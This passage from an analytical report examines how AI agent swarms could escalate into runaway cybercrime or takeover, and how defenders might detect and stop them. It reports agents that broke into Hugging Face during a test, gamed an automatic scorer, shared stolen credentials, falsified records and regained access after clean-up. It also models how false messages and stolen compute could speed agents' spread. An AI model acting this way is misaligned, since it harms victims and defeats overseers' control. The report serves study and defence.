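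The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also shared credentials. According to OpenAI's report, one agent posted a credential it had taken from Hugging Face's systems, and another used it to get keys to the company's cloud storage. The agents in both cases got their credentials without deceiving anyone, so these cases show only what could follow a successful deception. In both, one agent's discovery helped many others, whereas human gangs often keep valuable access to themselves or sell it.

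### Stolen money and computing power pay for more agents

Crawley and Tanaka list three ways agents could multiply through theft. They could use stolen keys to run more agents on a company's AI service, run open-weight models on hijacked computers, or copy their own weights to outside servers. Criminals already do something close to the first. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run AI models, and estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

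Those attackers appeared to be selling access to the models. An uncontrolled agent could instead use everything it stole to run more agents, which might then steal more. Criminals usually take out some of their profits, but an agent with no other use for money could reinvest all of it.

An agent's income would have to grow as fast as its expenses. If each copy runs on one GPU at $2 an hour, it costs $48 a day, and the 2,048 copies in the earlier example would cost about $98,000 a day. In 2024, the average loss from business email fraud reported to the FBI was about $129,000. If an agent kept the whole amount, one such fraud would pay for a single copy for more than seven years, or for all 2,048 copies for little more than a day.

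An agent would probably keep only part of the amount, because banks recover some transfers and money launderers take a share. The income would also arrive irregularly, so a group that depended on it might grow in jumps and shrink between them. An agent could use stolen computing power without laundering money, but only until the owner noticed. Of the four links, this one has the least evidence from agents.

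### False messages slow the response

Attackers have long interfered with the people trying to stop them. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They also flooded a power company's call centre with fake calls, which made it harder for customers to report outages. Workers restored power within hours by operating equipment by hand.

In 2023, American authorities warned that members of the hacking group Scattered Spider often joined their victims' calls about how to respond to the break-in, probably to learn what the security team was doing. An attacker on such a call could also mislead the team, for example by posing as a colleague and claiming to have already disconnected a server.

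An uncontrolled agent could delay the response by sending false messages to many people at once, using stolen emails to imitate their colleagues. If the number of copies is still growing exponentially with doubling time T, a delay of length d multiplies the final number by 2^(d/T). With a doubling time of one hour, a false message that delayed the response by three hours would lead to eight times as many copies. With a doubling time of one week, the same delay would add only about 1%.

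The agents in the July attack partly did this by falsifying entries in their own records, though METR found only small changes. Fooling a security team during an attack would be harder because people can call a colleague they know or check the server themselves, but those checks take time.

### When the links combine

Each link can increase m. Better deception and stolen credentials raise the success rate. More money and computing power allow more attempts, and a slower response gives each copy more time to make them.

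These effects multiply. Suppose m starts at 0.7, so the group of agents is shrinking. Stolen credentials that raise the success rate by 30% would increase m to 0.91, which is still too low for growth. False messages that let each copy make 30% more attempts would have the same effect. Together, the two would raise m to about 1.18, and the group would start to grow. The 30% figures are assumptions, but the example shows why two small improvements can be much more dangerous together than either alone.

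By the same multiplication, if defenders changed the stolen passwords and the success rate returned to its original level, m would fall back to 0.91 even if the false messages continued.

Human criminals already combine all four links, but their crimes do not double every day. People have to read the stolen files, talk to victims, recruit accomplices and move the money, which limits how quickly one crime can fund the next. An agent could read and talk much faster, but the whole cycle would not speed up if finding suitable machines and laundering money then became the slowest steps.

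## How likely is a runaway escalation, and what would slow or stop it?

No runaway escalation has happened yet, and nobody can calculate how likely one is. Experts therefore rely on judgement, and their answers range from about an even chance of an AI takeover within three years to "far-fetched". Some of them are also answering different questions. Hacking agents could do billions of dollars of damage before people stopped them, without coming close to taking over the world. That smaller disaster is considerably more likely than a takeover because much less has to go wrong.

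### Those who think it is near

After helping to investigate the July attack, Ajeya Cotra wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing the attack with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, not estimating the probability of a takeover. A typical case back then was one agent editing a test so that it would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days, and some sacrificed their own results to help the group. Cotra argues that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She expects leading agents to be capable of this by about the end of February 2027.

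Hidden agents could then tamper with the monitoring meant to find them and recruit newer models as the company trained them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of the company, when governments and armies might already depend on its systems. This route avoids the main obstacles facing an escaped agent, because the company would supply the computers, the electricity and the better models.

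The argument is weaker on motive. The July agents' goal was to pass a test, which is very different from aiming to control a company for years. Cotra replies that the agents made little effort to hide from people because they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and that they could easily have been stealthier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of something closer to ordinary cybercrime. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like July's could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His window opens in March 2027, so the forecast has not yet been tested.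 It is also a forecast about a swarm's capabilities and does not predict that such an attack will happen.

Other discoveries suggest that the July attack was not a one-off. Franzen describes how agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used more than 3,700 identities to leave roughly 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki. They traded answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers later found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorised messages. They also linked the agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software, that involved hundreds of malicious packages. The RubyGems case is the most worrying for escalation because worms have already spread through such libraries.

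Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, and he recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

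Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He puts the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years. If both estimates assume the same inaction, the risk would have to rise to about 25% in each of the second and third years to reach 50%.

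Christiano also sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is higher than the 10% figure because an AI system might have such power and not use it. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they learn to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The July attack fits this explanation well. But his forecast depends on AI far beyond today's, which might never need to steal or defraud anyone, so it is only indirect evidence about a runaway crime wave.

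### Those who doubt it

The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. The report defines loss of control narrowly, as cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. When it came out in February, no model had completed an attack on the AI Security Institute's simulated company networks, and nobody had published the experiments with self-copying agents and AI-driven worms.

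The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives no probability for a loss of control. It grew out of a meeting in May, before the attack on Hugging Face and the Zero Energy results. Both documents are out of date on what models can do, but they are still right that a lasting loss of control would require an AI system to have many abilities at once and keep using them while people fought back.

Security professionals have disputed Amodei's forecast more directly. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions leave out the steps between concept and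 reality. Sabin adds that Amodei seemed to be extrapolating from agents that had their safeguards turned off for a test.

Dhamani is probably right about the entire internet, but an attacker would not need all of it. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software providers. NotPetya did something similar in 2017 through one Ukrainian tax program.

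Sabin concludes that AI is making attacks faster, cheaper and more capable without reinventing tactics that defenders already know. Known precautions should therefore still work for prevention, but the finding is less reassuring about escalation, which depends on speed and cost. The Slammer worm, for example, spread faster than defenders could respond, even though a patch already existed.

### What criminals have done with AI so far

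If AI had already made hacking much more profitable, criminals would have good reason to use it and sell it to one another. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for signs that they were doing so in an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Most of the archive is unrelated to AI, so they selected 97,895 discussions that contained AI-related terms and started between November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They later extended the period to 10 July 2026, which brought the sample to 175,290 discussions. Software sorted the discussions by topic, and the researchers read about 3,200 of the earlier ones closely.

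The researchers found little change in hacking itself. Beginners got less from AI than from the ready-made scripts already on the forums, while skilled programmers used it to save time on routine code. Forum members were excited about "Dark AI", chatbots sold as having no safeguards, but few reported that it helped them. People claiming to be the developers of one such product admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability.

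AI had caught on in businesses that were already automated and earned little per attempt, such as filling websites with text to collect advertising money, running social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, people still did much of the work. From early 2026, forum members widely adopted Claude for coding, but they often complained that they could not make money from the projects they finished.

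The study also gives some evidence that safeguards work. By late 2024, ways around the leading chatbots' restrictions were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Members could use open-weight models instead but described them as slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues argue that this difficulty can keep a type of crime from growing even when determined people get past it, and they advise policymakers not to panic.

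Their conclusion is convincing for ordinary criminals up to mid-2026. The evidence is much weaker for spies and closed gangs, because the study covers forums that anyone can join. The researchers argue that a real breakthrough would have produced a visible market in tools and guides. That may be true of a technique worth selling, but a gang with a valuable advantage might keep it secret.

The sample also ends one day before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sabin reports that by September, Google and Anthropic had described several new cases of state-backed and profit-seeking hackers using groups of agents. Criminals had held back partly because they distrusted AI-written code, took pride in their own skills and enjoyed learning from one another. These attitudes would not restrain an uncontrolled agent, though it would face the same difficulty making money.

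### Computers that can run an agent

An ordinary botnet costs its owner very little because it runs on hijacked devices. A swarm of AI agents also needs models and the computing power to run them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that this dependence is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company can monitor its commercial models and cut off access to them, and attackers who switch to open-weight models have to pay for computing.

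Small models make hardware less of a limit on an agent's spread. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself between servers in the Palisade experiment, needs only one GPU. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, its 27 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card, so suitable machines exist in homes as well as data centres. An agent also wouldn't need to run the model on every computer it hijacked, since one machine with the model could direct many others running only simple software.

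Both workarounds have drawbacks. Compression can make a model less capable, and a single graphics card can handle only a few requests at a time. If a swarm relies on a few machines for planning, defenders need to find fewer machines to disrupt it. Scarce computing power is therefore more likely to slow a swarm and limit its skill than to prevent one. It would not hold back agents hiding inside an AI company, as in Cotra's scenario, until the company noticed the computing power they were using.

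### Defenders with the same AI

Defenders can use AI too, and they have some advantages over an intruder. A software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it. A security team can examine its whole network without having to hide, as Hugging Face did in July when its AI tools detected the attack. If both sides find the same vulnerabilities, defenders can stop intruders from exploiting the ones they patch first.

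Finding a flaw is now much faster than getting everyone to install the fix, so better AI could make well-run organisations safer while leaving a small hospital or a neglected server as exposed as before. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that the July attack might have done far more damage if it had hit a bank, hospital or government agency with weaker security than Hugging Face.

Mistakes also tend to do more harm to defenders than to attackers. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that a swarm could be dangerous without being perfect, because thousands of agents making good enough decisions quickly could cause serious disruption. An attacking agent that crashes a server can move on to the next one, but a defensive agent that wrongly disconnects a server may stop a hospital from working. The defensive agent's owner will therefore want a person to approve the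 decision, which takes time.

AI can also weaken existing defences. Hughes and colleagues explain that security software often catches mass fraud by matching text or behaviour to earlier cases, which works less well when AI varies every message.

### Turning access into money

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued in 2012 that the supply of money mules, rather than of stolen passwords, limited bank fraud. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers if they act in time, so a thief needs a mule to turn the transfer into something irreversible, such as cash. By this reasoning, a thief who steals a million passwords may earn little more than one who steals a few thousand. The forum members who built working software but couldn't profit from it had a similar problem.

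Hughes and colleagues add that criminal markets become saturated. When many people use AI to run the same scheme, they compete for the same victims and infected machines, and each earns less. A population of agents all running the same fraud could saturate its own market within days.

Cryptocurrency has weakened the limit since 2012. Nobody can easily reverse a ransom paid in cryptocurrency, so an extortionist can collect it without a mule, though converting it to ordinary money is still hard. An agent that needed only computing power could skip the conversion by paying a provider that accepts cryptocurrency.

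More importantly, an attack can do harm without making money. The July agents were pursuing a test score, and NotPetya did its damage even though it didn't work as a way to collect ransoms. The difficulty of making money is a strong reason to doubt that agents could support themselves through crime for months, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could cause a short, destructive outbreak on computers somebody else is paying for.

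### People who have grown wary

People resist manipulation partly by ignoring it, and heavy use of AI may make them more suspicious. On the forums Hughes and colleagues studied, romance scammers complained that potential victims had become wary of automated messages. Some victims had apparently turned to chatbots for company instead. Forum members advised one another to advertise that a real person was answering and to charge more for it.

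This should reduce the success rate as attempts increase, but it will not stop fraud that needs only a few victims. Scammers also adapt. One forum member said he answered messages with a cloned voice, which he said helped people trust him, and used faked photographs or video when people asked for proof. He is a criminal describing his own success, so he may be exaggerating.

Suspicion of strangers gives little protection when an attacker sends a message from a colleague's real account. Suspicion can also backfire in an emergency, because people who have learned to distrust urgent messages may ignore a genuine warning from their bank, employer or government.

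### What responders could do, and how fast

The usual responses to a break-in would also work against AI agents if people used them soon enough. Past cases give some idea of how quickly people respond.

| Response | Speed in a past case | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | About a third of machines infected by Code Red patched after 13 days | Intruders who are already inside |
| Revoking credentials and removing access | Hugging Face locked out the agents in about two days | Stolen credentials that nobody has noticed |
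| Cutting off computing | OpenAI shut down the last model nine days after connecting its agents to the break-in | Models running on other people's computers |
| Isolating networks | Minutes to unplug a machine, about ten days to rebuild at Maersk | Infected machines that need cleaning |

An organisation can cancel a password or key in seconds, but finding out which ones an intruder has stolen takes much longer. The intruder may also have created new accounts in the meantime, as agents did at OpenAI. Security teams therefore often watch an intruder before acting, so that they can close every route at once. Something that doubles every hour could double 24 times during a day of watching. Responders might have to accept an incomplete clean-up to slow the growth.

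When one company runs all the agents, cutting off their computing power is the most decisive response. The shutdown itself is quick, but someone must first identify the responsible models and decide to stop them. If the agents use an open-weight model, responders would have to contact many computing providers, perhaps in several countries, and the owners of any hijacked machines.

Isolating a network can stop an attack even when nobody understands it, but it also stops legitimate work. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline found ransomware in its office systems and shut down its main fuel pipeline as a precaution. The pipeline stayed closed for about five days, and petrol stations across the south-eastern United States ran out of fuel.

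### Circuit-breakers and authorised escalation

Deciding in advance who may take such steps could save days. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes different plans for accidents and adversaries. In an accident, AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, but none is trying to defeat human control. An adversary deliberately works against the people trying to stop it.

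For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically when activity passes a set limit. Stock exchanges already halt trading after a sharp fall in prices, and nuclear reactors shut down when safety readings go out of range. The pause gives people time to investigate and restart. Against an adversary, officials would instead authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The framework has three levels of severity:

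| Level | Automatic response to an accident | Authorised response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off switches, sandboxes and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks and data centres, with other countries' help |
| 2 | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Cutting power and industrial production |

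The harm a response causes should be roughly proportional to the harm it prevents. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers mostly unsuitable at level 2, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. At level 0 they are cheap, and companies could install them now. They would need protection from abuse, because an attacker who learned what sets them off could shut down a healthy service.

The July attack is hard to place in this scheme. It looks like an accident because OpenAI launched the agents itself and none is known to have sought permanent freedom. But the agents kept finding ways around obstacles, as an adversary would. OpenAI treated the server takeover in early July as something to repair, and agents were back on the internet a day after the company restarted its tests.

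Gruetzemacher warns about this danger more generally. Containing an AI system only pauses the problem, which resumes if people lift the restrictions before removing the threat. An adversarial system might even leave dormant copies to restart later. The framework does not explain how responders would initially tell an accident from an adversary. It would be safer to stop the activity automatically and then assume an adversary until the evidence suggests otherwise, though that means longer interruptions after harmless failures.

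### When nobody knows who is attacking

Governments would face a harder version of this problem. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" in which people playing senior US officials had to respond to destructive cyberattacks. Not knowing whether a foreign state, another human group or an AI system was responsible complicated their decisions, because each possibility called for a different response.

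Officials may threaten or retaliate against a foreign government that they believe is attacking, but if the attacker is actually an uncontrolled agent on hijacked computers in that country, they need that government's help to switch the computers off. Retaliating by mistake could start a conflict and end the cooperation needed to stop the agent. An exercise cannot show how likely such a mistake is, but real cases show how long uncertainty about the attacker can last. The United States and Britain took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, and Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it.

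Responders can act before they know who is behind an attack, because revoking stolen credentials and isolating infected machines help against any attacker. AI companies could also help identify the attacker sooner by quickly checking whether any of their own agents were involved and telling the victims.

### Drastic global measures

In a 2025 study, Michael Vermeer of RAND examined what governments might do if an AI system had spread around the world and ordinary responses had failed. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considered AI tools built to fight the rogue system, a shutdown of the internet, and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons detonated high above the Earth.

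Vermeer described two hypothetical kinds of AI tool. One would hunt down and remove the rogue system, and the other, "digital vermin", would multiply and compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer was unsure whether the vermin could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher pointed out that the hunter would probably need as much freedom as its target. Governments would then have released a second powerful agent that they might not be able to stop.

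Some governments can shut down the internet within their own countries. Egypt's government cut off nearly all access for about five days in January and February 2011. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, estimated that this cost at least $90 million. The shutdown was possible because a few companies provided most of the country's connections. The global internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no common off switch, and Vermeer considered a complete shutdown particularly difficult.

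Gruetzemacher argues that a partial shutdown could still disrupt an AI system, although copies would probably keep spreading in places that remained connected. The shutdown would also hinder responders, as disconnection did during the Morris worm outbreak. Today it would disrupt hospitals, payments and food deliveries too, and responders would need another way to communicate.

A nuclear detonation at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electrical equipment over a huge area. In 1962, an American test above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, more than 1,300 kilometres away, and its radiation damaged satellites. Using nuclear weapons this way against AI would also damage the power grids and communications that people need to survive, and another nuclear state might mistake the launch for an attack.

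Gruetzemacher mainly recommends preparing for the side effects of a shutdown, such as by securing food and medicine and adding backup power, because leaders might otherwise hesitate to order one even when they needed it. But under the framework's rule of proportion, even the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears would not justify cutting off power that billions of people depend on. A shutdown that drastic makes sense only against a takeover of the kind Christiano describes. Against a botnet, governments would have to rely on patching, revoking credentials, shutting down models and isolating parts of the network.

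## Which signs would show that harm is escalating?

Revoking credentials or shutting down models helps only if someone decides to do it in time. OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble weeks before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face but let the tests continue. A warning sign is useful when people know its normal level, how often it is wrong and what to do when it changes.

### What makes a good indicator?

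A security team could watch for escalation by counting the new administrator accounts on its company's network each day. It would first need a baseline, because 40 new accounts in a day may be alarming at one company and normal at another. It would also need to know how late the count arrives. If the delay is 30 days, harm that doubles every week will have grown about twentyfold by then. False alarms must be rare enough that staff keep investigating alerts. Finally, someone has to decide in advance how to respond to a rise, such as by suspending every account created in the past hour until its owner confirms it.

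Few indicators do well on all four counts. Odd behaviour by an AI agent can appear weeks before any harm, but most of it never leads to harm. Confirmed financial losses are much better evidence, but they come after the damage.

### Seven indicators of a loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of serious threats. Analysts first list indicators, which are behaviours that could in theory signal a loss of control. They then look for indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. The institute proposes seven indicators, and the July attack matches several of them.

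| Indicator | Meaning | July 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing the wrong goal while seeming to cooperate | Partly: agents tried to hide their cheating from an automatic scorer |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control | Yes, for coordination: about 700 agents joined the attack |
| Deception | Giving people false beliefs | Weak: agents falsified some records, but only in small tests |
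| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Unclear: agents regained access after a clean-up, but apparently to finish their tasks |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or other resources beyond set limits | Yes: internet access, credentials and administrator accounts |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Skilfully pursuing a goal that worked in training but that nobody intended | Probably: agents attacked a company to pass a test |
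| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing good behaviour while in use | Not in use, though misbehaviour rose during a training run |

Coordination between agents was the most striking feature of the July attack, but the institute lists it under manipulation, where few people would look for it. Coordination would be easier to monitor as a separate indicator.

### Where the warning levels fit badly

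The institute also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. The July attack has features of every level from 1 to 4.

| Level | Definition | Fit with July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators seen in research, testing or live use | None |
| 1 | Indicators seen only in research or controlled tests | The agents were taking a test, but the victim was a real company |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in live use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator | Few comparable attacks had happened |
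| 3 | Several incidents in live use with a consistent pattern | Other companies' agents had also reached real systems during tests |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Several indicators, some concealment and modest harm, but not widespread |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale | Poor: OpenAI could still shut its models down |

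The definition of Level 4 lists four features, but it is unclear whether an incident needs all of them. Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the scale, offers a simpler test in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). People can still reverse the situation at Level 3 but may begin to lose that ability at Level 4. OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped the agents, which suggests Level 3 at most.

The levels also combine how common incidents are with how bad they are, and none of the definitions mentions speed. This combination suits a gradual loss of control, which the institute considers the most likely kind, but it suits a fast attack much less well. The first escape of a self-copying agent might do Level 5 damage in a weekend, while such incidents were still isolated enough for Level 2.

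The scale's baseline levels, 0 and 1, were also out of date when the institute published them, because it found that all seven indicators had already appeared in live use. Officials could still use the scale to question AI companies, but two ratings would work better, one for how widespread the behaviour is and one for how hard a particular incident is to stop.

### Early, concurrent and late indicators

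The institute's indicators describe how AI systems behave, but tracking crime and manipulation also requires measuring what happens to victims. The delays below are rough estimates, and several depend on how closely anyone is watching.

| Group | Indicator | Data source | Delay | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Agents acquire accounts, computing or money without permission | AI companies' logs, cloud providers' billing records | Minutes with live monitoring, months without it | Someone gave vague permission or misconfigured a test |
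| Early | Agents coordinate without permission | AI companies' records of messages and shared servers | About two weeks at OpenAI in May 2026 | Developers designed the agents to share files |
| Concurrent | Attackers use flaws sooner after disclosure | Government lists of exploited flaws, decoy servers | Days to weeks | Defenders have become better at spotting attacks |
| Concurrent | Attacks show no human operator | Victims' logs, AI companies' account records | Days to months | A person launched an automated tool and left it running |
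| Concurrent | Coordinated false accounts appear in bursts | Social media platforms' sign-up and posting data | Hours to weeks | A marketing campaign, or real users reacting to news |
| Late | Breach reports rise | Privacy regulators | Days to file, weeks to publish | Several companies report the same attack |
| Late | Fraud losses rise | Police and consumer agencies | Months to more than a year | More victims come forward |
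| Late | Insurance claims rise | Insurers | Months | More companies have bought cover |

The early indicators are the most useful, but they are visible mostly to AI companies and cloud providers. If an agent ran an open-weight model on hijacked computers, no AI company would have logs of its activity, and the first visible sign might be an attack.

The average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack always looks too short for recent flaws, because only fast attacks on them can have been seen so far. Analysts can avoid this by comparing the share of flaws that attackers used within, say, seven days of disclosure. The average also misses attacks that start before disclosure. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace reports that such attacks are frequent (Jones (2026), in *Security after signatures*), though Darktrace sells products to detect them.

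Fraud figures arrive too late to guide an emergency response. The FBI publishes each year's losses the following spring, so money stolen in January takes about 15 months to appear in the total. Figures from AI companies can be just as old. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a report on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The bans began in March 2025, and the summary came out in June 2026. Such reports help set a baseline, but responders need the same information within hours.

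### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Several of these indicators changed in autumn 2026. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether attacks rose by 20% or tenfold.

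The UK cyber agency attributed the AI-driven attacks to people using AI tools built for red teaming, in which security staff test a system's defences by attacking it with permission. The tools exploited known weaknesses and generated so much activity that defenders could easily detect them. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. If that happens, the number of detected attacks could fall while the real number rises.

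Japan has much better figures. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), companies sent the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, fewer than 200 breach reports a month in spring, then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Daily rates allow a fair comparison because the periods differ in length. The monthly counts below come from the commission's summary of recent breaches through unauthorised access, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*.

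| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the spring rate, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the baseline. The October rate was five times the September rate and 15 times the average for the previous fiscal year, when companies filed 1,256 reports.

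The number of reports can exceed the number of attacks because, as the regulator notes, a contractor and its client may both report the same event. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) gives an extreme example from 13 November, when one attack on a service run by the company Plaid led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed a report, that attack would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October.

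Double counting probably does not explain the whole rise. Reports of leaks affecting more than a million people increased from seven in the three months of spring to 22 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose 18-fold, though from a very small base, and duplicates could inflate this figure too. The increase in large leaks makes it less likely that companies had simply started to report more minor cases. In a separate count by MM Research Institute, cited by Jiji Press, breaches at providers of cloud services for businesses rose from fewer than ten a month until summer to 52 in November.

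Japan's ruling party was already speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space" by 12 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*). The regulator's breach counts reached the international press later, at the end of the month, in reports such as Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The government announced an emergency package about a week after that, SecurityWeek reported. The figures may have helped justify the package, but they came too late to help stop the attacks they counted.

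Security companies were also running out of staff. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, describes a Reuters survey of 16 companies, which reported that breaches had risen by 30% to 100%. Some had turned away clients who needed help. This makes their counts less reliable, because a company at full capacity can't record a further rise. But the refusals are a useful sign of escalation, because victims who can't find help are direct evidence that harm is growing faster than the capacity to respond.

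On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-driven campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American civilian networks, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI used the term "super intelligence", which could alarm readers unnecessarily. A presidential order tells agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", and the FBI was describing human hackers.

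One of their tools was ARTEX, a freely available program for testing network defences, released in July. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The code-hosting site GitHub no longer offered ARTEX after 8 October, but that did little to stop its spread. A scan covering June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and authorised testers, so the count measures adoption of the tool rather than the number of attacks.

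All three warnings therefore attributed the attacks to people using AI. The late indicators from that autumn measured growing harm but could not show whether anyone had lost control of an agent. Better evidence on this came from the logs of AI companies, which had found their own agents acting without permission during the summer.

### A false alarm in November

In mid-November, technology failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration within about a week. The aviation failure grounded planes for hours. The public had spent weeks reading about AI-driven attacks, and these failures looked like another one. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, describes a wave of panic buying.

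The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that cybercriminals had caused them. Associated Press reporters found that the outages seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). AI may have contributed indirectly, because companies were hurrying to patch flaws that AI tools had found, and rushed patches can cause failures.

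Outages are a poor indicator of AI-driven attacks. They can rise because attackers are succeeding or because defenders are working faster. The public also had no baseline for how many large outages happen in an ordinary week.

A real attack is easier to miss during a cluster of false alarms. That month, the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident and attackers breached an unclassified system at the CIA, so dismissing every incident would also have been a mistake.

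### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when the thing it tests for is very rare. Suppose investigators examine 10,000 AI-driven break-ins, of which uncontrolled agents carried out ten and people directed the rest. A test that flags 90% of the uncontrolled agents and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise nine correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so only about 1.8% of its alarms will be correct.

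Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

P(U | A) = P(A | U) × P(U) / P(A) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

P(U | A) is the probability that the agent is uncontrolled (U) given that the test raises an alarm (A). All the input figures are invented, since nobody knows how rare uncontrolled agents are among real attacks.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few real cases. If the test wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human-directed attacks, about 47% of its alarms would be correct. If it instead caught all ten uncontrolled agents but still wrongly flagged 5% of human-directed attacks, only 2% of its alarms would be correct.

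Combining indicators also helps. If a second test is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, the probability that an agent flagged by both is uncontrolled rises to about 24%. With a third such test it reaches 85%, although requiring all three alarms would miss almost three of the ten uncontrolled agents. Indicators that share a cause add much less, so five outages in a week are weaker evidence if hurried patching caused several of them.

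Security companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to find a single threat among billions of events and stresses that each network needs its own baseline.

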